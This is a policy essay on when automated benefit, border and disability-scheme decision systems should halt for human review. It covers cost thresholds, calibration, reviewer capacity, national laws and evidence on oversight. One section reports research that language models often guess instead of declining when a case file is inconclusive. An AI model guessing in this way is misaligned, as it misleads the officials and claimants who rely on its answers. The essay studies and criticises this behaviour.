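Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly confirm a quarter of the actions they should block and wrongly block 5% of the valid ones. Review then costs r + 0.25(1 − p)W + 0.05pM, and the range of p in which it is worthwhile shrinks from 0.05–0.90 to about 0.16–0.76. Review is worth less when it catches fewer mistakes, which has the awkward implication that an agency with careless reviewers has a better case for automatic suspension than an agency with good ones.

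### Whether 90% means 90%

The calculation requires p to be a real probability, but many programs produce scores that only look like probabilities. A score is calibrated if about nine in ten of the cases that receive 90% are right, and likewise at other levels. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains this with a weather forecaster. A weak test checks whether the average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days. A stricter test, which the paper credits to Dawid, requires a match at every level, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

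Calibration isn't enough to make a score useful. The DWP's Targeted Case Reviews found an error in 21% of claims. A program that scored each of those claims at 21% would have passed both tests but wouldn't have helped anyone choose whom to review.

Without calibration, the cost rule gives wrong answers. If the system is right in only 75% of the cases it scores at 0.90, each automatic suspension has an expected cost of £100, compared with £40 for a review. Out of every 10,000 people whose payments stop, 2,500 lose them wrongly, instead of the 1,000 implied by the score.

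*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using Chow's rule when the confidence scores are only estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and reports better results on real data from choosing cut-offs by their total cost. But an agency mainly needs to know which side of each cut-off a case falls on, not its exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

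To find out, it has to take a random sample of the cases on which the software acts alone and have officials establish the truth. The cases that officials review anyway are the doubtful ones, so using only those would save work but give a misleading result. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how relying on reviewed cases goes wrong in software that estimates its own accuracy from expert reviews. The software gets no feedback on answers that it releases without a review. If it overestimates its accuracy on one type of case, it stops referring those cases and so never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy until enough reviews have come back. An agency could be similarly cautious with a new system by having officials review nearly everything at first.

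### Deciding fewer cases to make fewer mistakes

With a higher cut-off, the software decides fewer cases but gets a larger share of them right. Researchers call this selective prediction. In another invented example, the software raises 1,000 flags. It is right on 97% of one group of 400, 85% of a second group of 300 and half of the remaining 300.

| Cases on which the software acts | Mistakes | Error rate |
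|---|---|---|
| The best 400 | 12 | 3% |
| The best 700 | 57 | 8% |
| All 1,000 | 207 | 21% |

An agency with a target of at most 10% errors would let the software act on 700 cases. Under the cost rule this is a mistake, because the software is wrong in 15% of cases in the second group, so each automatic suspension there has an expected cost of £60, compared with £40 for a review. The target permits these suspensions because it applies to the average error rate, which the first group's good results lower, rather than to each case as the cost rule does.

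Conformal methods give a statistical guarantee that holds even if the model's scores are unreliable. The agency starts with cases whose correct answers it knows and measures how far the model's scores tend to be from those answers. For each new case, the software then produces the set of answers it cannot rule out, such as "emigrated", "still here" or both. If the set contains both, the case halts. With a setting of 90%, the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

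The 90% applies to all cases taken together, so the software can be wrong in more than 10% of the cases it decides. If half of all cases end with both answers in the set, those sets always contain the correct answer, and every mistake falls in the other half. Up to 20% of the cases that the software decides can then be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method that controls a more useful figure, the error rate among the answers the software gives. It estimates the error rate for each possible cut-off from a set of checked cases, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. The margin is larger for small samples. If officials check 100 cases and find five wrong, the upper limit at 95% confidence is just over 10%, so the cut-off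 misses a 10% target. If they check 1,000 and find 50 wrong, the limit is a little over 6%.

The guarantees cover averages, not Dora's own case, and they no longer hold if the population changes. They also depend on the checked cases having been recorded correctly. If the agency recorded everyone who didn't answer a letter as having emigrated, the method only guarantees that the software's output will usually match those records.

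### Language models that decline to answer

An agency that uses a language model to read case files needs the model to decline to answer when the file doesn't settle the matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Guessing is always the better strategy when a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit.

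The OpenAI paper proposes stating in each question how answers will be scored. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. The cost rule uses the same arithmetic. In the illustration above, a correct automatic suspension saves the £40 review and a wrong one costs £360 more than the review would have, also a ratio of nine to one.

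Progress on this has been slow. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that all four benchmarks it examined still reward any attempt at least as much as declining to answer. *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that even large models often fail to abstain when they should. However, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work by Bonagiri and colleagues in which telling AI agents to quit when unsure made them substantially safer and hardly less helpful.

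*Knowing When to Quit* also distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from those that one particular model can't. A booking record doesn't show whether Dora boarded the plane, so a better model wouldn't help. The agency needs to get another record or ask her.

### When the review queue is full

The three-way rule assumes that an official is available whenever a case halts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that much of the earlier research on referring cases to people also ignored limits on capacity.

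Suppose 1,000 flags arrive each week, with the same illustrative costs as before. For 400 of them p is 0.95, for 300 it is 0.80 and for 300 it is 0.50. The rule sends 600 to review, but officials can handle only 300. They should review the cases at 0.50, where a £40 review replaces an automatic suspension with an expected cost of £200. If the agency insists on clearing every flag that week, the software automatically suspends the 300 people at 0.80, and 60 of them wrongly lose their benefit. The cut-off has in effect fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, although neither the evidence nor the harm has changed. Reviewing those 300 cases would cost £12,000 and prevent £24,000 of harm. But the agency would pay for the reviews while claimants bear most of the harm, so it has little financial reason to hire more reviewers.

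Saketos and colleagues describe software that refers a question to an expert when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of referral / cost of an error). This has the same form as 1 − r/W, but the cost of referral includes the delay to later cases, so the cut-off changes with the backlog. When the queue is full, the software can't refer anything and gives its own answer. That may be sensible for a service that answers questions, but in a benefits office people would lose their income without a check because the staff were busy.

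Slow reviews can have the same effect. If Dora has emigrated, the agency loses £44.95 for each week she waits for a review. A four-week wait raises the expected cost of review from £40 to £40 + £179.80p and lowers the cut-off for automatic suspension from 0.90 to about 0.62. The agency's own delay would then let it suspend her without a check on weaker evidence.

A stop condition should therefore fix the cut-off in advance and bar the program from lowering it when the office is busy. The backlog also needs a limit, because if 600 cases arrive each week and officials clear 300, 3,000 people will be waiting after ten weeks. Once the queue reaches that limit, the program should stop raising new flags until officials catch up.

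Public bodies often rank people and intervene only with the top k, where k is the number their staff can handle. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a response to limited staff and money. If the ranking decides whose payments stop, whether a person loses theirs depends on who else the program flagged that week.

Making officials work faster can also make them less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy changes as their workload builds up, and sets upper and lower limits on how much work they receive. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) shows how automating most cases can increase the total amount of human work. For example, an office might spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or 10,000 minutes in all. If it automates the 800 easy cases but spends three minutes checking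 each of them, and the 200 hard cases that remain take 40 minutes each, the total rises to 10,400 minutes.

Real reviews probably cost much more than £40. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that around 6,000 staff were working on Targeted Case Reviews by March 2025, and that they completed 923,630 reviews in the year ending that month. That is about 150 reviews per person, or perhaps 200 if there were fewer staff earlier in the year. Assuming each member of staff costs £35,000 a year and completes 200 reviews, a review costs £175. With W still at £400, the cut-off drops to 0.56. Checking a single flag should be quicker than reviewing a whole claim, but the rule can allow suspensions on weak evidence if W is too low.

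### Objections to the calculation

Some people would reject this approach because they think certain wrongs should not be priced. They believe the state may not take the money a family lives on without checking, and that saving £40 is the wrong kind of reason for skipping the check. The Treasury partly agrees. The Green Book accepts that some costs can't be expressed in money, and tells officials not to judge a proposal by a single ratio.

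It also recommends calculating switching values, the values of key figures at which the decision would change. At p = 0.95, automatic suspension is cheaper than a £40 review only if W is below £800. An agency can judge whether a family's missed rent is worse than an £800 loss without pricing it exactly. This answers the objection that the harm is hard to measure, but not the objection that every claimant has a right to a check. Where the law grants that right, as the U.S. Code does for many federal matches, the calculation can help an agency decide which cases to check first, but the agency must still do the checks.

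A more practical worry is that agencies choose the figures. An agency pays for reviews and missed cases out of public money, while most of W falls on claimants, so the agency has a reason to set W low. Official estimates in this area have favoured automation before. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) warns that a government estimate of £6 billion in potential savings leaves out the cost and effort of achieving them.

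M also leaves room for choice. The Green Book treats an accidental overpayment as a transfer from the government to the recipient, so society loses only the cost of sorting it out. Under the same guidance, officials should count money lost to fraud in full and assume fraud if there is any doubt. Suppose the £800 in the illustration consists of £700 in overpaid benefit and £100 of staff time. Then M is £100 for an honest mistake and £800 for fraud, and the cut-off below which the agency should drop the case is 0.40 for a mistake and 0.05 for fraud. Publishing W, M and r would at least let outsiders argue about them, and a body other than the agency could set W.

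A low overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the software is often wrong. Suppose 1,000 cases score above the cut-off, and the software is wrong about 5% of the 900 younger claimants and 30% of the 100 older ones. The overall error rate is only 7.5%, but each automatic suspension of an older claimant has an expected cost of £120. There is little public evidence on how error rates differ between groups in real systems. *FOI 1637* (2024), a freedom of information request to the National Audit Office, cites the auditor as saying that the DWP's fairness tests were largely inconclusive but showed some bias toward older claimants in some models.

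Agencies can remedy this by checking calibration separately for each group and halting more cases where it is poor. This requires enough checked cases in every group, and records of characteristics such as disability, which the agency may not hold. Simply having the software decline more often may not help, because its confidence estimates may reflect biases in the model and its data, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns.

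Finally, scores lose their calibration when the population changes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list several causes, including shifts in the labour market, new policies, and people learning to evade detection. An agency can also cause the change, as HMRC did when it dropped the payroll check it had used in its pilot. Retraining on recent cases may not fix the problem if the model's past decisions shaped those cases.

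The best defence is to keep sampling. Each month, officials could check whether 200 randomly chosen automatic suspensions were correct. If more than 20 were wrong, a programme-level stop would bar further automatic suspensions until the agency had recalibrated the scores. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that public bodies short of technical staff find it hard to monitor their models. But an agency that can't do 200 checks a month doesn't know p, and shouldn't use the rule to suspend anyone automatically.

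## Reserving the decision for an official

The cost rule works when the program has to settle a question of fact, such as whether Dora has emigrated, which an official with enough time could find out. But suppose she flew to her mother, nursed her for four months and came home. If the law lets payment continue during an absence "with good reason", somebody has to decide whether her reason was good enough, and no sample of checked cases contains the answer. Some lawyers and several governments conclude that software should halt wherever a decision requires judgement, however accurate it is on questions of fact, and leave that decision to an official.

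### Where judgement begins

In a submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) illustrate the boundary with two versions of an invented benefit. In the first, anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database qualifies, and a computer can look up the name at least as accurately as a clerk. The second is for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. The computer can still check citizenship, but a human has to assess how likely the applicant is to become poor.

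Discretion is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. Evaluative judgement is slightly different, because the official has to apply a vague standard to the facts. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, gives deciding whether to open an investigation as an example of discretion, and deciding whether somebody has made "reasonable efforts" as an example of evaluation.

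The legal argument for halting is that a parliament which grants discretion wants someone to consider each case, and a program that gives everyone in a category the same answer hasn't done that. The practical argument is that drafters can't foresee every situation, and discretion lets an official avoid an absurd or cruel result.

But a caseworker with the discretion to make an exception for Dora can also refuse one to a claimant she dislikes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a permanent conflict in the work of judges, police officers and social workers, who must treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances. Algorithms appeal to governments partly because they are expected to be consistent. Anyone arguing for reserving decisions for officials therefore has to show that individual consideration is worth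 the inconsistency it brings, not just that people are kinder than programs.

### Discretion as the dividing line in Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany* that commentators read this as limiting full automation to cases that computers can handle easily and courts can fully review. Most German states have since adopted the section, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024).

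The section is less protective than it sounds, because tax and welfare, where automated decisions are most common, have their own procedural codes with a looser rule. Those codes let an authority fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Under the German tax code, tax returns have a free-text field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should consider, and filling it in counts as a reason for an official to look at that part of the return. A benefits agency could put the same field on its letter to Dora.

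Section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act also requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of relevant facts the person has supplied, even if the automated process would not have found them. The social code contains the same duty. If Dora writes that her child fell ill and she cancelled the flight, the agency must consider this even though its software reads only departures and returns.

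But that duty helps only people who get a chance to write. Since 1976 the Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities skip hearing the person affected when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle, who wrote the chapter's legal analysis, thinks this exception needs revising now that technology has made it easier to hear people.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, divide the work within a case between officials and software, instead of dividing the cases between them. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. An official could judge whether Dora's reason for travelling was good enough and record the answer, and the software could then work out the payment and issue the decision. The software must follow processing rules that people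 have written in advance from the law, so it cannot be a model that learns its own criteria.

Finland also requires authorities to offer a free way to ask for reconsideration of an automated decision, and software may not decide that request. An authority needn't offer this when it has given the person what she asked for and nobody else has a stake in the matter.

### Impact and human involvement as the dividing line

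Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whether a person must make the final decision depends on how much harm the decision could do. A federal department fills in a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but at the upper two "the final decision must be made by a human", in the 2021 wording quoted by Green.

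Canada's approach catches cases that the German test misses. Cancelling a residence permit on a fixed date may involve no discretion and still ruin someone's life. In Canada, though, a small discretionary grant could go through without an official considering it. The approach is also weak because the department rates its own system, and the levels depend heavily on whether harm is reversible. An agency that thinks paying arrears later makes up for a suspension could rate Dora's case as moderate and let the program decide it.

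The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a third test, which is whether a human took part in the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most important for public bodies.

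The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person nominally approve the automated result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily when refusing credit. Fraenkel-Haeberle cites a commentator's objection that the ruling replaces a clear test, whether a person was involved, with the question of how much the score influenced that person, which is difficult to prove.

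Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Significant automated decisions are now generally lawful, with tighter limits where they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The person must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. For most decisions, the change moves the official's involvement from before the action to after it. Dora would have a right to complain to a person only once her money had stopped, so this safeguard isn't a stop condition.

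| Rule | When an official must decide first | Likely effect on Dora's suspension |
|---|---|---|
| German social code | There is a reason to handle the case individually | An official looks at it once she disputes the record |
| Finland | Some part of the case needs individual consideration | An official assesses where she lives, then software issues the decision |
| Canada | The system is at one of the two highest impact levels | Depends on how the agency rates its system |
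| GDPR | No exception applies | Automatic if national law authorises it with safeguards |
| UK since the 2025 Act | Mainly where sensitive data is involved and no exception applies | Automatic, with a human being available afterwards |

### Software that may grant but never refuse

Under an asymmetric rule, software may approve a case or put it in a queue, but only an official may refuse it. This avoids having to classify every decision. ETIAS, the EU's travel permit scheme, works roughly this way. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software that helps allocate humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so this is evidence of what a designer can build, not of how it works in an aid office.

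Brennan and colleagues would apply the asymmetry to discretion itself, generally barring software from exercising it unless the result is unambiguously good for the person affected. This compromise is sensible because people don't need protection from prompt approval of their claims. For a benefit already being paid, the equivalent rule would let software continue or increase payments but not suspend them.

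However, people in a queue can miss out without anyone formally refusing them. If there is money for 300 households and a family is 900th on the list, it gets nothing and has no refusal to appeal. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households and, in its rural evaluation, missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. An asymmetric rule therefore has to treat households left out when the money runs out as having been refused.

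Partial approval causes a similar problem. A program that grants a disabled man 10 hours of care when he asked for 30 has refused him 20 hours, and the agency shouldn't be able to count this as a grant. An official who receives only the cases that software declined to approve may also come to expect that they deserve refusal, which could bias the review.

### Australia's case for automating judgement

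Australia's government took the opposite approach in a bill it introduced in May 2026. The bill was mainly meant to slow growth in the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people with disabilities. It also let the head of the agency running the scheme arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

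The government's main reason is the volume of claims. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and couldn't do so by hand. Computers already handled many of them, and the department wanted express legal authority for this. It also argued that much of what the law calls judgement requires no judgement. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if its chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim arrived in time, on the right form and from someone entitled to make it. Although being satisfied is a state of mind, a computer can check the date a claim arrived.

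The chief executive must first publish an instrument listing circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and each answer must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide. A case that fits the list gets the listed answer, and any other case goes to a human decision-maker. In the department's example, software could immediately approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

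This is a stop condition, and in some ways it is better specified than Germany's, because the boundary has to be written down case by case. But it treats approvals and refusals alike, so the instrument may also list circumstances in which the answer is always no. The department expects software to reject claims that would exceed a person's funding limit.

The effect of automating a deadline depends heavily on how the instrument is drafted. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the bill cut the time for making a claim from two years to 90 days, with later claims allowed only in exceptional circumstances. A program can check whether a claim is late, but if it rejects every late claim, nobody considers whether the claimant was in hospital or had another good excuse. An instrument that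 sent late claims to an official would avoid this, while one that made lateness a ground for automatic refusal would remove the exception in practice.

Brennan and colleagues, who work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, said that, as far as they knew, no Australian law had expressly automated discretion before. They objected that the minister could later extend automation to almost any decision in the scheme, including those about what support a person needs, and that parliament couldn't veto the chief executive's instrument. They also pointed to the government's record, which included unlawfully cancelling job-seekers' payments through an automated system. New Zealand had just taken a more cautious approach. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), its government promised that a welfare law passed in May would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion.

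Their strongest criticism is that, under the bill, only the chief executive can replace an automated decision that isn't "correct or preferable", and she can't delegate the power. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, she would have 66 a day to correct. She also has no duty to consider a request for correction. The department replies that existing rights of review are unchanged and that people can use the complaints process. In an article for UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher argued that the bill removed the regular internal review by a more senior officer. The revised memorandum does clarify that the chief executive can personally review an automated decision that the law makes reviewable.

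Parliament passed the bill in August, and it received royal assent on 20 August 2026, according to PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force. Under the timetable in the original bill, the automation provisions took effect a week after assent.

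The critics won few concessions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes two July amendments relevant to automation. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the whole law in 2029. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) covers the changes the Senate made in August and lists none on automation. The Senate's changes do give participants 28 days to respond to notice of a debt before the agency says whether it will recover the money.

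### Whether officials catch the errors

Both sides in Australia assume that a case is safer once it reaches an official. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence for this assumption. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

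Green thinks all three approaches fail. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a person who approves the output without properly reviewing it. Discretion doesn't help if people are bad at telling when the algorithm is wrong. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, though they broadly agree that reviewers need the authority to disagree, some understanding of how the system works, and a habit of considering all the evidence. Worse, a promise of oversight can make a faulty system acceptable to the public, and the agency can then blame the system's errors on the clerk who approved them.

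In field studies, officials have erred both by trusting automated outputs too much and by overruling them. London police officers checking live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that assess defendants before trial, typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. An office that often overrules its algorithm could therefore still be making decisions worse.

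The most encouraging evidence for official review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff had their own information about the family and the call, which is probably why they noticed the errors.

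Experiments with officials don't show blind obedience either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the last of three experiments, 1,345 civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In an earlier experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, when they had good reason to be careful. The experiment also measured deference in an imaginary case, so it provides little evidence of how many errors a tired official would catch in routine work.

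A newer study, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, used a court trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on bail. Across 1,891 first arrests, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, as measured by the defendants' later behavior. But the algorithm on its own did worse than the judge. The researchers could only estimate a range for part of that comparison, since nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision.

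Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms fits the police and bail evidence but is too strong as a general rule. The officials who did well in Allegheny County had information the program lacked, while the police officers in London were mostly comparing the same two faces as the software. If this explains the difference, an official will add little by looking only at Dora's missing return flight, but may add a lot by phoning her.

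### What makes a review real

An official needs time to investigate each flag. An official who must clear 60 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, which is enough to reread the travel record but not to reach Dora, let alone her neighbour. The agency should set a minimum time per flag based on how long a proper check takes.

The official also needs evidence from outside the program. For Dora, this means the original booking, any reply to the letter, and the payroll and school records that the agency may lawfully consult. It would probably help if the official formed a view from this evidence before seeing the software's recommendation, so that she could compare the two.

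The authority to overrule is easier to check. In Australia, staff who assess older people for home care collect the information, but a program classifies each person's needs and the assessors can't change the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported 834 requests for internal review, some from people the tool had put on a lower level of support even though their health had worsened. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July. In November, a Senate committee was still asking for assessors to have that power, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

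Brennan and colleagues expect the same problem with a new tool for assessing NDIS participants. A spokesperson for the agency said it was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would use it. Under the announced plans, the assessors could ask for a fresh assessment with different inputs but couldn't amend the resulting budget, which would reduce their role to data entry.

Finally, the agency has to measure both how often officials overrule the software and whether they were right to, because the overrule rate means little by itself. If the software proposes 1,000 suspensions and officials block 50, the overrule rate is 5%. The review is perfect if those 50 were the only wrongful suspensions. But if 200 were wrong and officials blocked only 40 of them, along with 10 that were right, the rate is still 5% even though four in five wrongful suspensions went through. To find out how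 accurate the officials are, the agency can mix old cases whose correct outcomes it has established into their normal work, without telling them which ones they are.

The same method could show whether review by an official should count as a stop. An agency would take several hundred past flags, have a separate team determine whether each was correct, and give them to officials carrying their normal workload. Half the officials, chosen at random, would see the program's recommendation along with the file, and the other half would see only the file. None of the studies above did this for benefit suspensions.

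If officials who see the recommendation block nearly all of the wrongful suspensions, their review works as a halt. If they let many through while officials who see only the case file catch them, the recommendation is causing the errors, and hiding it until officials have formed their own view may prevent them. If both groups miss many, an official's signature shouldn't lift the halt, and the agency would need a second source of evidence before it could suspend anyone. Green would require agencies to show that their oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the algorithm at all.

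## Uncertain identity

When the official phones, Dora may say that she never booked a flight, and the record may really belong to another woman with the same name and date of birth. Until the agency separates the two women's records, the program may well find the same match every month. The agency will rarely be certain whose record it is, so someone has to decide how much certainty is enough and who carries the risk in the meantime.

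### Scoring a possible match

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a method for deciding whether two records belong to the same person when no reliable shared number connects them. It compares the records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is below 100% because people move house, change their names and mistype things. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) calculates both from pairs of records already known to belong to the same person or to different people, by counting how often the field agrees in each group.

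A field's weight is the logarithm of m/u if it agrees and the logarithm of (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally negative, if it disagrees. The pair's score is the sum of these weights. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the strength of the evidence.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The surname and date of birth on the travel record match those on Dora's benefit record, but the address doesn't.

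| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 1% | Agrees | +6.57 |
| Date of birth | 98% | 0.01% | Agrees | +13.26 |
| Address | 80% | 0.1% | Disagrees | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | 17.51 |

The date of birth counts twice as much as the surname because strangers rarely share a date of birth. The different address counts only slightly against a match because one person in five has an out-of-date address somewhere.

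The method then needs two thresholds. Suppose the agency sets them at 10 and 25. The software drops any pair below 10, treats any pair above 25 as a match and sends the rest to an official for review. Dora's pair scored 17.51, so it goes to an official. If the addresses had agreed too, the score would have been 29.47, and the software would have joined the records without official review.

The agency sets the thresholds by choosing how many false matches and how many missed matches it will tolerate. A missed match is a pair of records that belong to one person but that the software fails to join. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule sends the fewest pairs to review for any two such error rates. The proof doesn't help the agency choose the rates, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice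 of thresholds subjective.

A false match between two health surveys makes a statistician's table slightly less accurate, but a false match at a benefits agency can stop the wrong woman's payments. The agency's upper threshold should therefore depend on what it is about to do. A score of 17.51 is high enough to send Dora a letter asking whether she travelled, but far too low to suspend her payments.

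The scores can also mislead because the method assumes that when two different people's records agree on one field, they are no more likely to agree on another. Twins who live together share a surname, a date of birth and an address, so in this example they score 29.47 and the software merges their records. A missing field lowers the highest possible score. If Dora had no fixed address, she could never score above 19.83, and every possible match would go to review. An agency that lowered the threshold to clear that queue would accept weaker evidence against homeless people than against everyone else.

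*Analysis of Linked Files* points out that the original method also evaluates each pair of records separately, so one record can be linked to several people. If the software links one passenger's departure to both Dora and her namesake, at least one of the links must be wrong. Such a conflict should always trigger a halt. Some programs keep only the higher-scoring link, which removes the conflict but may pick the wrong woman because her score is a fraction of a point higher.

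### Why large searches find strangers

A score of 17.51 means that the pattern of agreement is about 186,000 times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two. A match with this score can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the agency has a million claimants, one of whom took the flight. About one stranger in a million shares both surname and date of birth with the traveller, so the search will return roughly one such stranger. The real traveller shows the same pattern, including the changed address, only about 19% of the time. The chance that a claimant with this score is the traveller is therefore about 16%.

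Face searches have the same difficulty. Suppose a border agency compares one photograph with a million stored faces, and the software wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000. The search will produce about ten wrong candidates. Even if it also finds the right person, only about one candidate in eleven is right. If the person isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong.

At the same error rate, a passport gate that compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in her own passport would let through one impostor in 100,000. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the agency also knows how many comparisons it will make. Ranking the candidates helps because the right person will usually be near the top, but a search for someone who isn't in the database also produces a top candidate.

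A stricter setting reduces false matches but misses more of the right people. Independent evidence works better, and helps much more than a second look at the same two photographs. If the agency knows the person's date of birth from another source, and one stranger in 10,000 shares it, checking it reduces the average number of wrong candidates from ten to 0.001.

### Two European halt rules

The European Union has designed a halt of this kind into its border databases. Its multiple-identity detector will compare identity records across systems that hold visas, asylum claims, border crossings and police alerts. eu-LISA, the agency that runs them, describes four colours of link between records:

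| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| White | The records belong to one person, legitimately |
| Green | They belong to different people with similar details |
| Yellow | They may belong to one person, and an official has to check |
| Red | An identity fraud or an unjustified second identity |

A yellow link resembles Fellegi and Sunter's middle zone. In the definition EU Monitor reproduces, the two sets of data are similar but also differ significantly, and the responsible authority must verify each such link manually. Under the founding regulation, no legal consequence may follow from a red link alone. So even when an official has found fraud, the red link is a reason to check the underlying records and doesn't by itself justify turning someone away.

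The green link would help Dora most. Once an official had distinguished her from her namesake, the system would keep a record of it, so the next search wouldn't raise the same false match. Many agencies could copy this cheaply.

The detector does not seem to be working yet. Biometric Update (2026), a trade news site, reported in June that eu-LISA was still connecting it to the asylum database. A 2023 timetable, also covered by Biometric Update, had set the detector's launch for the end of 2026. eu-LISA now expects the whole framework to be operational by 2027. The detector's value will depend on how many yellow links appear and how many officials can check them.

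Article 14(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is stricter on paper. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database, typically without their active involvement. Nobody may act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Having two reviewers check a match separately reduces errors only if they don't make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms a quarter of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about 6% of them. If they are looking at the same two blurred images and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 25%.

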